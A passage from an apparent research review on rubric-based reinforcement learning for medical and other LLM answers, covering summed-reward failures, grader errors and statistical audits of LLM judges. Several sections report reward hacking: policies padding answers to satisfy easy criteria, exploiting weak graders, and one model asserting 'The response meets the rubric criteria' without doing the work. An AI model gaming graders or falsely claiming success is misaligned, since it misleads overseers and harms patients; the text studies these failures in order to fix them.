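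A Qwen3-8B policy trained this way scored 53.6 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for ORBIT's method and 46.3 for the method of Gunjal and colleagues. This lead can't all be attributed to the experts' corrections, because the reward formula and the reward model changed too. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues relabelled an existing set of preferences with each method's rubrics and fine-tuned the same model on the results. On that experiment's benchmark, their method led ORBIT's by only 1.1 points and that of Gunjal and colleagues by 2.9. The two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, but the smaller lead suggests that much of the lead on HealthBench came from the design of the reward.

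### An outcome that isn't a rubric score

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (October 2026) avoid using a rubric as the test in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They work at the investment company Vanguard, where experts' time is scarce. They trained a model to rewrite a user's question so that a search program would find the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria. A rewrite should preserve what the user wants to know (0.35), keep the important names and numbers (0.25), be specific (0.25) and be cleanly written (0.15). An LLM judge applied these criteria throughout training, and the reward combined its score with a measure of how well the search had worked.

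The researchers tested the policy on about 9,000 general-knowledge questions by checking whether one of the top three documents contained the answer. One did for 71.9 percent of the original questions, 71.9 percent after training on the search measure alone, and 74.0 percent when the reward included the experts' rubric. With 9,000 questions, a gain of 2.1 points is about three standard errors, even if the two sets of results are treated as independent. Changing the rubric's share of the reward from 15 to 45 percent made little difference.

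The policy can't have achieved this gain merely by learning to satisfy a rubric, because the test counts documents. But adding the rubric also meant having a language model read each rewrite, and the main comparison has no run with a rubric written by a model alone. A model might well have proposed the same four criteria. Bansal and colleagues also tested on questions that need no knowledge of finance, so the study is better evidence for using a small amount of human judgment than for using specialists.

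### Why a HealthBench score can't reveal every loss

The medical comparisons rely mostly on scores from an LLM judge that checks answers against criteria physicians wrote in advance. Those scores can't show what written criteria leave out. If no criterion covers the order of an answer, a policy that puts the warning about black stools near the end scores the same as one that opens with it. Physicians reading answers during training might have taught the policy to put the warning first, but its score would not rise. Similarly, training could make answers less appropriate for the particular patient without lowering the score.

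An example from Wang and colleagues shows how this happens with a real criterion. A parent asks how much adult cough syrup to give a ten-year-old. The physicians' criterion calls for exact doses by age, such as 10 to 20 mg of the active ingredient for children between six and twelve. The untrained model gave an example in which a 20 kg child gets 60 mg, three times the top of that range. The judge correctly marked the criterion as unmet, but it explained only that the answer gave no dose by age and didn't mention the overdose.

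An average can also hide losses that the criteria do measure. As ORBIT's overall score rose from 7.0 to 37.3, its score for communication quality fell from 57.5 to 42.1, but completeness rose from 0.8 to 48.9 and more than offset that loss. A patient might not accept worse communication in exchange for more complete answers, and the overall score can't show whether the tradeoff was good. Wang and colleagues attribute some of the weaker results in their experiments to rubrics that encouraged wordier answers.

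The circularity also favours training criteria that resemble the test's. This should have helped the physicians' rubrics in the comparison by Gunjal and colleagues, since those rubrics came from the same benchmark as the test. Machine-written rubrics matched them anyway, which strengthens the evidence about explicit criteria. The result is still weak evidence about tacit judgment, because neither the training rubrics nor the test could record much of it.

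Ding and colleagues, like Gunjal and colleagues, used the same judge for training and testing. Judges' scores differ enough to make comparisons between papers unreliable. The untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 7.0 on HealthBench-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 24.4 with Qwen2.5-72B.

### The comparison that would isolate the expert's contribution

A decisive experiment would train copies of one policy with the same questions, judge, reward formula and number of steps, but different criteria. One group would train on criteria from a model that had seen no expert's answer, vote or rubric. Another would train on the same criteria after physicians had edited them. A third could train on criteria that physicians wrote after reading the policy's own answers, because someone who edits a list may not notice what is missing from it. Each group would need several runs to distinguish the effect of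 the criteria from chance differences between runs.

Different physicians would then compare the policies' answers to new questions without knowing which policy wrote each one. They would choose the answer they would rather a patient received and note any dangerous error, even if no criterion covered it. The researchers would also have to control for answer length, since it swayed the lawyers in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

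This need not take much of physicians' time. If they preferred one group's answers 55 percent of the time, about 780 independent comparisons would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. At two minutes each, roughly what the lawyers took, that is 26 hours of physicians' time, compared with the 632 hours that went into *ClinAlign*'s labels and rubrics. *ClinAlign* has already trained one policy on the drafts and another on the edited versions, so a blind comparison could start with those two and require no new training.

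## Training runs in which scores rose and answers got worse

Until someone runs that comparison, the best evidence comes from tests whose criteria differ from the ones used in training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training a small model on rubrics raised its score on one set of HealthBench criteria and more than halved its score on another, although physicians wrote both sets.

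### More criteria met, fewer sound decisions

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps on medical questions from RubricHub, a public collection. Language models wrote its rubrics, which usually have 20 to 30 criteria per question. The researchers used Doubao-mini, a small ByteDance model, to check which criteria each answer met. The reward was a weighted sum, as in the earlier warfarin table.

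DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the model's answers to HealthBench conversations for "coverage" and "appropriateness". The coverage score used the conversation-specific criteria, which mostly require particular content. The appropriateness score used the consensus criteria, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example whether a referral to emergency care is clear. About two consensus criteria apply to a typical conversation.

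Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The usual HealthBench score alone would have shown an improvement.

The answers had become almost four times as long, from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters, and the judge marked both consensus criteria for that conversation as unmet. One criterion warns against an emergency referral so wordy or indirect that it distracts the parent from seeking care. In another answer, the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters.

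When the researchers repeated the runs and tested the models on 300 conversations during training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300, so stopping at step 50 would have avoided less than half of the loss.

### How easy criteria make up for a missed referral

The cause that the researchers propose is the addition. Let p₁ be the probability that the policy's answer meets the first criterion, w₁ that criterion's weight, and W the total weight. Then

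expected reward = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / W

If training raises p₁ by some amount, the expected reward rises by w₁/W times that amount, however hard the criterion is and whether or not the answer meets the others. If two criteria have the same weight and one is easier to learn, the same amount of training raises the reward more through the easier one. A reminder to drink plenty of water can earn as much reward as a correct decision about urgency, and nearly every model can already write the reminder. This argument is about which answers score highest, and doesn't prove that GRPO will find them.

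Suppose the woman on warfarin mentions that her stools have turned black, and the answer she gets is graded on a rubric of ten criteria, each with a weight of 1. Three concern urgency: the answer should send her to hospital now, say that she may be bleeding internally, and tell her not to wait for her next appointment. Four concern her medicines, and three concern how well the answer explains things. The table shows how many criteria each of three possible answers meets.

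| Answer | Urgency (3) | Medicines (4) | Explanation (3) | Summed reward | Grouped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, sends her to hospital | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Long, no referral | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Longer still, no referral | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

If the policy writes four short answers and four long ones, the summed rewards average 0.55. GRPO then gives the short answers an advantage of −1 and the long ones +1. Training then makes the policy less likely to send her to hospital.

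The last column shows the scores when criteria are grouped. An answer gets a group's full weight if it meets every criterion in the group, and nothing otherwise. The long answer meets seven criteria but completes no group, so the short answer now scores higher.

Grouping also changes which improvements are worth making. If the policy meets the criteria independently of one another, raising the probability of one of them increases the expected reward by

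(weight of its group / W) × (product of the other probabilities in the group)

for each unit of increase. Suppose the policy mentions internal bleeding 90 percent of the time and tells her not to wait 90 percent of the time, but sends her to hospital only 10 percent of the time. Under the sum, raising any of the three by ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected reward. Under grouping, raising the referral by ten points adds 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.024, while raising either of the others adds 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.0027. The missing referral has become nine times as valuable as more of what the policy already does.

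The third answer in the table shows the weakness of this repair. It never sends her to hospital, yet it earns 0.7 for completing the other two groups because the groups' scores are still added together.

One rubric from the training set has both features. It scores answers to a user who has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, using 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. An answer earns 8 points for stating that the pain followed an accident, which the user already said, and 10 for listing urgent warning signs. Grouped together, the criteria for recognising the emergency are worth 59 points. An answer that fails that group can still earn the 154 points for possible diagnoses and the expected tests, or 66 percent of the total.

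The researchers also tested what the reward encourages, without any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed, on a scale with a maximum of 100. Naming a concrete item from the checklist, with no analysis, raised the summed reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about a point, so the effects of the needless test and the deleted advice are hardly distinguishable from noise. Deleting the advice may have lowered the reward so little because many original answers already failed the relevant criterion or repeated the advice elsewhere.

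### Which changes to the training helped

The researchers propose a fix called ProRubric, which involves no physicians. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. The training judge then gives one verdict per group.

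The table compares this repair with simpler changes. Each row averages three training runs, except the first, which required no training. The main runs had no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
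| Sum, with critical criteria counted three times | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, with a moderate drift penalty | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Sum, with a strong drift penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Sum, plus one criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
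| ProRubric, with a moderate drift penalty | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |
| ProRubric, plus one criterion on appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. ProRubric recovered slightly more, and so did Gunjal and colleagues' method of asking the judge for one overall rating. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit within each group reached 36.3, so the strict rule that everything in a group must hold is probably not what matters. In all these methods, the judge no longer scores each criterion alone.

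ProRubric's score of 36.8 is still 17 points below the untrained model's. The researchers explain that the reward is still summed across groups, so extra material continues to earn reward, and the answers remain three times as long as before training. They also argue that the untrained model's high score partly reflects cautious answers that fail most of the other requirements. ProRubric with a moderate drift penalty seems a better compromise, since it gained 3.9 points of coverage and lost 6.1 points of appropriateness.

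Tripling the weight of critical criteria did not help, even though raising one weight had fixed the ranking in the four-line warfarin rubric. Only 13.5 percent of the criteria counted as critical, so the others probably still supplied most of the reward. The strong drift penalty restored appropriateness mainly by preventing the policy from learning much.

The researchers' evidence for ruling out length as the cause is less decisive than they suggest. Halving the limit made answers 42 percent shorter and left appropriateness almost unchanged, but those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The two trained models with the highest appropriateness were also among the three with the shortest answers. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because ProRubric with the added criterion produced answers of 9,200 characters and scored 16 points higher than the summed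 reward, which produced answers of 6,800.

To test whether the training data were at fault, the researchers had the model imitate the answers that come with RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score. On HealthBench, appropriateness rose to 66.3, higher than in any reinforcement learning run, with no loss of coverage; the ordinary score was about the same as ProRubric's. The problem evidently came from turning the rubrics into a summed reward, not from the data. Imitation did lower accuracy on MedQA by 5.7 points, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged.

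The problem is also worse in medicine. On four criteria applied to every field, such as whether an answer addresses the main request first, training on summed rubrics lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in creative and other writing. In medicine, naming an item without analysing it earned about a third as much as adding substance, a larger share than in any other field.

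### Grader errors and missing criteria

Scores can also rise while answers get worse because the grader makes mistakes or the rubric has gaps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes. In a grader error, the grader credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, a mistake that a better grader would catch. In a rubric omission, the answer gets worse in a way that no criterion covers, so even a perfect grader would miss it.

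They trained Qwen2.5-7B on RubricHub's medical and science questions, once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. For reference they used a panel of three leading models from different companies. To measure grader error, they gave the panel the same answers and the same criteria every 25 steps, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

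A criterion is newly credited if the training grader marks it as met now but didn't 25 steps earlier. The rate therefore covers only credit the policy gained in those 25 steps.

In medicine, the share of the weak grader's new credits that the whole panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. The increase was about the same in models two and four times as large. Under the strong grader, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The initial 39 percent includes the weak grader's ordinary mistakes, so the increase is better evidence of exploitation than the level. But part of the increase may have come from genuine improvements becoming rarer, which would make errors a larger share of the new credits.

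An agreement study would have given little warning. On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority 82.9 percent of the time and wrongly credited only 10.3 percent of all criteria. gpt-oss-120b agreed 92.1 percent of the time and wrongly credited 4.8 percent. The two graders differed by nine points in agreement but by more than forty in the final exploitation rate.

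Training with the weak grader still improved the policy somewhat. Its HealthBench score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then slipped to 27.7 by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader reached 31.6.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a model describe why each of 53,447 false credits occurred and a smaller model sort the descriptions. Three errors recurred. In 36.0 percent of cases, the criterion had several parts and the grader gave credit when the answer met only some of them. For example, it might credit "advises a clotting test within a few days" to an answer that recommends a test but gives no date. In 34.6 percent, the grader treated something the answer implied as if it were stated. In 29.4 percent, it accepted a related point in place of the exact one, such as "antibiotics can affect warfarin" for "this antibiotic strengthens warfarin". The weak grader made about seven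 times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

The second problem persisted with a better grader. The panel of three models preferred the medical policy trained with the strong grader to the untrained model on 85.8 percent of questions when it applied the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when it compared the answers without a rubric. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89.

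The likely reason is that 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight rewards an answer for including something, and only 8.6 percent concerns errors or content to avoid. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of criteria about errors or content to avoid that it met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims. The proportion of false claims did not rise along with the rubric score, so the extra errors seem to come mostly from the answers' greater length.

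HealthBench's physicians put 22.5 percent of the weight in their rubrics on errors and content to avoid, more than twice the share in the machine-written rubrics. That fits the suggestion by Gunjal and colleagues that models are worse than experts at anticipating pitfalls. But nobody has trained models on both kinds of rubric to see whether the extra penalties prevent the decline in answer quality.

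The result depends partly on the instructions given to the judges without rubrics, which stressed factual correctness and required a long list with several errors to score below a shorter, accurate answer. The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench questions, where the judges with rubrics preferred the trained model on 68 percent of the questions with a clear winner, and those without rubrics preferred the untrained model on 57 percent. Each configuration had only one training run.

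Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to what rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the way rewards add up criteria. The second study's results support both explanations. Grouping the existing criteria with ProRubric recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness. Keeping the sum but adding one general criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered 8.2. Using both changes recovered 17.1. Appropriateness was among the qualities that the rubrics mostly omitted, so the gain from the new criterion alone is what one would expect if the theorem about omitted attributes applies here at least roughly.

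The researchers leave the added criterion out of their own method because it nearly duplicates what the test measures. Even this crude version of the missing standard was useful, though the training judge applied it badly. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro rechecked a sample of the untrained model's answers that the judge had failed on this criterion, it rated 52 percent of the verdicts unwarranted.

### Credit for content that isn't there

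Some grader errors are as basic as crediting an answer for content it doesn't contain. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a heart patient who asks how often to attend check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule differs by region. The criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only states that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

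To find out how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it, leaving the general remarks. Of the two judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 percent of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 percent. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the general remarks and left the required content, the judges gave credit in 93.1 and 95.0 percent of cases, respectively. Some deletions may have been incomplete, but the judges often gave credit for general remarks.

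One false credit can make GRPO reinforce an answer it should discourage. If an answer scores 0.60 in a group of eight that averages 0.55, GRPO reinforces it. But if 0.10 of that score was credited by mistake, the correct score is 0.50 and the correct average is 0.5375, so the answer is below average and GRPO should have discouraged it.

Fan and Yoon observed the effect while training on HealthBench's criteria, which physicians wrote. The reward rose, but the score from a panel of stronger judges fell. Physician-written criteria therefore offer little protection if a weak model decides whether answers meet them.

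Their remedy has the judge score each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The answer's credit for that criterion is the lowest of the three scores. With the full method, which also revises the rubrics during training, Qwen3-4B scored 13.0 for accuracy on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 10.6 under ordinary GRPO. Removing the evidence checks lowered the full method's score by 1.2 points. Each figure comes from a single run.

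A policy can also learn to claim that its answer is correct. In *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a model first imitated a larger model's answers to science questions. The larger model had seen the rubrics and been instructed to maximise the score. The smaller model then trained on rubric rewards from Qwen3-32B. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, it wrote that it had presented the derivation and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." This answer earned full marks although it contained no derivation, while another model's answer with actual formulas earned 0.648.

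By step 600, 75.2 percent of the answers contained claims of this kind. When the same judge regraded all the answers with instructions to ignore such claims and quote supporting text, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The judge's ordinary errors were enough to produce this behaviour, whereas Wang and colleagues had to add a bonus for self-praise to get similar behaviour in the earlier experiment with planted flaws.

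Removing the instruction to maximise the score did not solve the problem. The policy then learned to write outlines that told the reader to "discuss" or "provide" what the question had asked for, and the judge gave full marks to some of these too. It worked much better to train the policy, before reinforcement learning, to match the larger model's next-word probabilities on answers the policy had written itself. The larger model had access to the rubric. After reinforcement learning, only 1.7 percent of answers contained suspicious claims, and regrading lowered the score only from 0.894 to 0.889. This method needs no expert, but it does need a stronger model and a good rubric.

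### How far to trust the final judges

Language models gave nearly all the final verdicts in these studies, and no physician read the trained models' answers. Medical experts contributed in only two ways. Physicians wrote criteria for HealthBench, and the researchers checked the judge models against medical experts' marks on answers from other models.

The choice of judge has a large effect on the size of the loss. Three models applied the consensus criteria to the policy trained on summed rubrics:

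| Judge | Before training | After training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 19.3 |
| Doubao-lite, related to the training judge | 78.0 | 69.8 | 8.2 |

The answers got worse according to all three judges. A judge related to the one that supplied the reward would probably understate the loss, but the table can't establish the loss's true size. On HealthBench's existing set of physician marks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached a macro-F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician, but those marks are for ordinary answers. Nobody knows whether a physician would grade an 11,700-character answer as strictly as DeepSeek-V4-Pro does or as leniently as Doubao-lite does.

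The difficulty remains when the criteria are removed. When two judges compared medical answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model 65.7 percent of the time, excluding ties, and GPT-5.6 Luna preferred it 93.6 percent of the time. On the science answers, Luna preferred the untrained model 90.3 percent of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 1.2 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently favored the more complete answers despite their length, and Luna did not. In medicine, physicians and patients should decide whether a more complete answer is worth the extra length.

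The reference panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues has a similar limitation. They compared several graders with medical experts on about 3,200 marks. The panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on macro-F1 (out of 100), the strong training grader scored 80.2, and the weak one scored 76.3. The panel's members were therefore about as accurate as the strong grader they were checking, and some of the 15 to 21 percent of new credits that they rejected may have been correct. The much larger rise under the weak grader is harder to attribute to the panel's errors, especially since the HealthBench score fell during the same period.

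### Slowing the decline and knowing when to stop

The simplest remedy is to keep changing which criteria the policy is rewarded for meeting. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step. They removed the same criteria for every answer to a question, so GRPO could still compare the answers. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns credit only part of the time, whereas an answer that is better in many ways keeps most of its advantage whichever criteria remain.

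In one study, GPT-4o-mini graded Qwen3-8B's answers during training, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded its answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. In the medical run that used all the grading criteria, Sonnet's score on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and averaged 28.2 between steps 400 and 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score on the same test kept rising to 72. When half the criteria were removed at each step, Sonnet's average over those later steps was 30.1. In science, the later average was 57.4 with half the criteria removed and 50.4 with all of them.

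Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 in the ordinary run. Removing near-duplicate criteria together helped a little more, adding 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. Removing 60 percent of the criteria was worse than removing none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. Nearly all these results come from single runs.

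In medicine, scores peaked at 31.5 with dropout and 31.2 without it, so a developer who had stopped the ordinary run near step 240 would have done about as well. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the training grader's score was still rising, and Sonnet's list price is 20 times GPT-4o-mini's.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no grader. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers to each question, and calculate how much less likely it would be to write the same words without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. When the policy was trained with the weak grader, the gap stopped narrowing midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak grader's score kept rising.

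The gap measures the policy's answers only against answers that follow the rubric, so it can't reveal a decline in anything the rubric leaves out. Detecting such a decline requires a reader who isn't using the rubric, such as a second model or an expert who audits a sample.

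## How few expert labels are enough to measure a grader's error

Experts' time is expensive, so a developer may hope that several LLM judges can check one another. When judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear, and another model could rewrite it without an expert's help.

### Repairing a grader without expert labels

*Agreement Without Alignment* tested this idea with five judges from three companies. A model split each rubric into separate clauses, and the judges applied them to a small set of examples. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses that caused the most disagreement. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other clauses, chosen at random. The researchers used human labels only to evaluate the results.

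On news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha. Rewriting the random clauses made almost no difference, so the judges had evidently been reading the disputed clauses in different ways. But the judges' ratings came no closer to the experts' ratings of the same summaries. Their rank correlation with the experts' average changed by −0.007, with a 95 percent interval from −0.037 to 0.021.

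On HealthBench, the rewriting had no detectable benefit of either kind. This was a weak test because the procedure changed only 5 of the 34 consensus criteria, and those 5 covered 15 percent of the items.

The researchers' explanation is that the editor cannot know which reading of an ambiguous clause the experts meant. Suppose a criterion says that the woman on warfarin should have a clotting test "soon". Some judges accept a test within a month, while others require one within days. If the editor writes "within a month" when the experts meant days, the judges will agree, but the rubric will be worse. The researchers suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses and a few human labels to settle what they mean.

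Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, discarded disputed criteria instead of rewriting them. They gave each criterion a score:

(1 + number of answers on which all judges agree) / (2 + number of answers)

They kept the criteria that scored at least 0.80. If the judges agree on nine answers out of ten, the criterion scores 10/12, or 0.83, and is kept. Agreement on eight gives 0.75, which is too low. This filter, which used no human labels, raised the kappa between the judges' majority and human marks from 0.604 to 0.743 on the legal tasks that Yang and colleagues' lawyers had judged.

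Some of that gain may come from removing hard questions rather than answering them better. A criterion such as "expresses appropriate uncertainty" is likely to divide the judges, and is also among those a developer would most want an expert to grade. The filter needs at least three judges, and it brought no gain on HealthBench, where there were only two. The filter also left a bias in place, with the judges marking between 55.6 and 62.9 percent of the legal criteria as met, compared with 47.1 percent for the humans.

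A developer can't correct for this by assuming that judges are always lenient. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three LLM judges were stricter than experts about whether research plans met their criteria. Removing an apparent bias can also make a judge less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that correcting for length made a judge worse at picking the best news summaries, because the human raters also tended to prefer longer ones. Without some expert labels, the developer can't tell whether a correction is helping.

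### Combining a small audit with many automated grades

Suppose a grader has marked 10,000 of a policy's answers and passed 80 percent of them. The grader then marks another 200 answers, chosen at random from the same policy, and physicians audit those 200.

| | Physician passes | Physician fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 136 | 24 | 160 |
| Grader fails | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 144 | 56 | 200 |

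The 24 false passes are 12 percent of the audited answers, and the 8 false fails are 4 percent. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine the two sets of marks. The method extends one that survey statisticians have long used:

estimated pass rate = grader's pass rate on all answers + average of (expert's mark − grader's mark) on the audited answers

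A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. The average difference is (8 − 24) / 200, or −0.08, so the estimate is 80 − 8 = 72 percent.

The uncertainty comes from both samples. The differences have a variance of 0.16 − 0.08² = 0.1536, and the grader's marks have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The 95 percent margin is therefore

1.96 × √(0.1536 / 200 + 0.16 / 10,000) = 0.055

or 5.5 percentage points. The physicians' 200 marks alone would also give 72 percent, but with a margin of 6.2 points. To reach 5.5 points without the grader, they would have to mark about 257 answers. The grader has saved them 57.

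A better version gives the grader less weight when its marks are less informative. This is the idea of *PPI++* (2023), and for a pass rate it amounts to

estimate = experts' pass rate on the audited answers + λ × (grader's pass rate on all answers − grader's pass rate on the audited answers)

If the grader passes more of the audited answers than of the rest, the audited sample was probably easy, so the formula lowers the estimate. A weight λ of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. The best weight depends on how closely the grader's marks follow the experts'. Here it is 0.64, which reduces the margin to 5.1 points, about what 300 expert labels would give without the grader, instead of the 200 used.

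The next table gives the number of audited answers needed for other margins, assuming the same error rates and 10,000 automated grades. The last column gives the total audit time at two minutes per answer.

| Margin, in points | Experts alone | Original method | Tuned weight | Expert hours, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 | 77 | 59 | 52 | 2 |
| ±5 | 310 | 242 | 208 | 7 |
| ±3 | 860 | 704 | 588 | 20 |
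| ±2 | 1,936 | 1,743 | 1,365 | 46 |

A day of a physician's time is therefore enough to discover that a grader is too lenient by 8 points, but not to compare two similar policies. With 200 audited answers from each policy, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 7 points, so the audit could easily miss a real improvement of 5 points.

Tuning matters because the original method can give a less precise estimate than the expert labels alone. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), this happens when the variance of the grader's marks is more than twice their covariance with the experts' marks. The judge that Ren chose for the midwives' assistant meets this condition. Given its error rates on HealthBench, the original method with 200 physician labels and 10,000 automated grades would be only as precise as about 140 physician labels alone. With a tuned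 weight, it would be as precise as about 245.

The margins also assume that the audited answers were not used to improve the grader. If the developer rewrites the grader's instructions to fix mistakes found in the 200 answers, it needs a fresh sample, because those answers no longer measure the grader's error on new ones. The Mayo Clinic team avoided this problem by revising its judge on simulated questions and testing it on real ones. The margins also assume that the marks are independent. If physicians mark ten criteria on each of 20 answers, the 200 marks give less information than 200 independent ones, because a poor answer tends to fail several criteria at once.

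### The factor-of-two limit

Collecting more automated grades soon stops helping. If ρ is the correlation between the grader's marks and the experts', each expert label can do the work of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, however many answers the grader marks. In the example ρ is 0.58, so the limit is 1.5. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no other unbiased method does better when experts audit a random sample and both kinds of mark are pass or fail.

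They also proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is no better than the model it grades, meaning that it agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers pass. Such a judge can't cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose 990 of 1,000 answers are good and the judge agrees with the experts on 990, so it makes ten mistakes, as many as the model. The judge is most useful if it flags all ten bad answers and its mistakes are ten false alarms, which means half of its 20 flags are wrong. In this best case ρ² is 0.495, and each expert label combined with the judge gives as much precision as 1.98 expert labels alone.

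The theorem's condition often fails in medicine, where a grader can be more accurate than the model it grades because checking an answer can be much easier than writing one. In the worked example, the grader agrees with the physicians 84 percent of the time and the policy passes 72 percent of the time, so the theorem doesn't apply, although the saving is still below a factor of two. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. The Mayo Clinic's judge was also right more often than the assistant it graded, and its error rates imply that each expert label could replace more than three. With Ren's judge, each label would replace about 1.2.

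Dorner and colleagues tested judges on multiple-choice questions and on comparisons between chatbots. The judges reduced the number of labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama-2-7B. Letting the judge express a degree of confidence instead of a verdict increased the saving somewhat, but it still stayed below a factor of two when the models being evaluated were stronger.

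An agreement rate alone is a poor measure of a grader's error. A grader that agrees with experts 84 percent of the time can overstate the pass rate by as much as 16 points or understate it by as much. If it errs in opposite directions on two models, it can rank them wrongly even when their true pass rates differ by 30 points.

One way around the proof is to accept a small bias to get a steadier estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the audited answers to estimate a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then finds the pass rate that best fits all the marks while keeping the error rates within those ranges. This lowered the average squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with methods that treat all answers alike. Estimating the judge's errors separately for answers it was more and less confident about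 lowered it by up to about 30 percent compared with the best alternative. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30 percent reduction is equivalent to having about 40 percent more labels. The gains were largest when there were the fewest labels.

### Reusing an audit after the model changes

A policy changes throughout training, and a developer would like to avoid a new audit after each change. But the developer can't safely reuse the −8-point correction, because it depends on how many answers were good when the physicians read them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends a different correction, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect diagnostic tests.

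It uses two rates. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the grader passes, here 136 of 144, or 94.4 percent. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, 32 of 56, or 57.1 percent. Then

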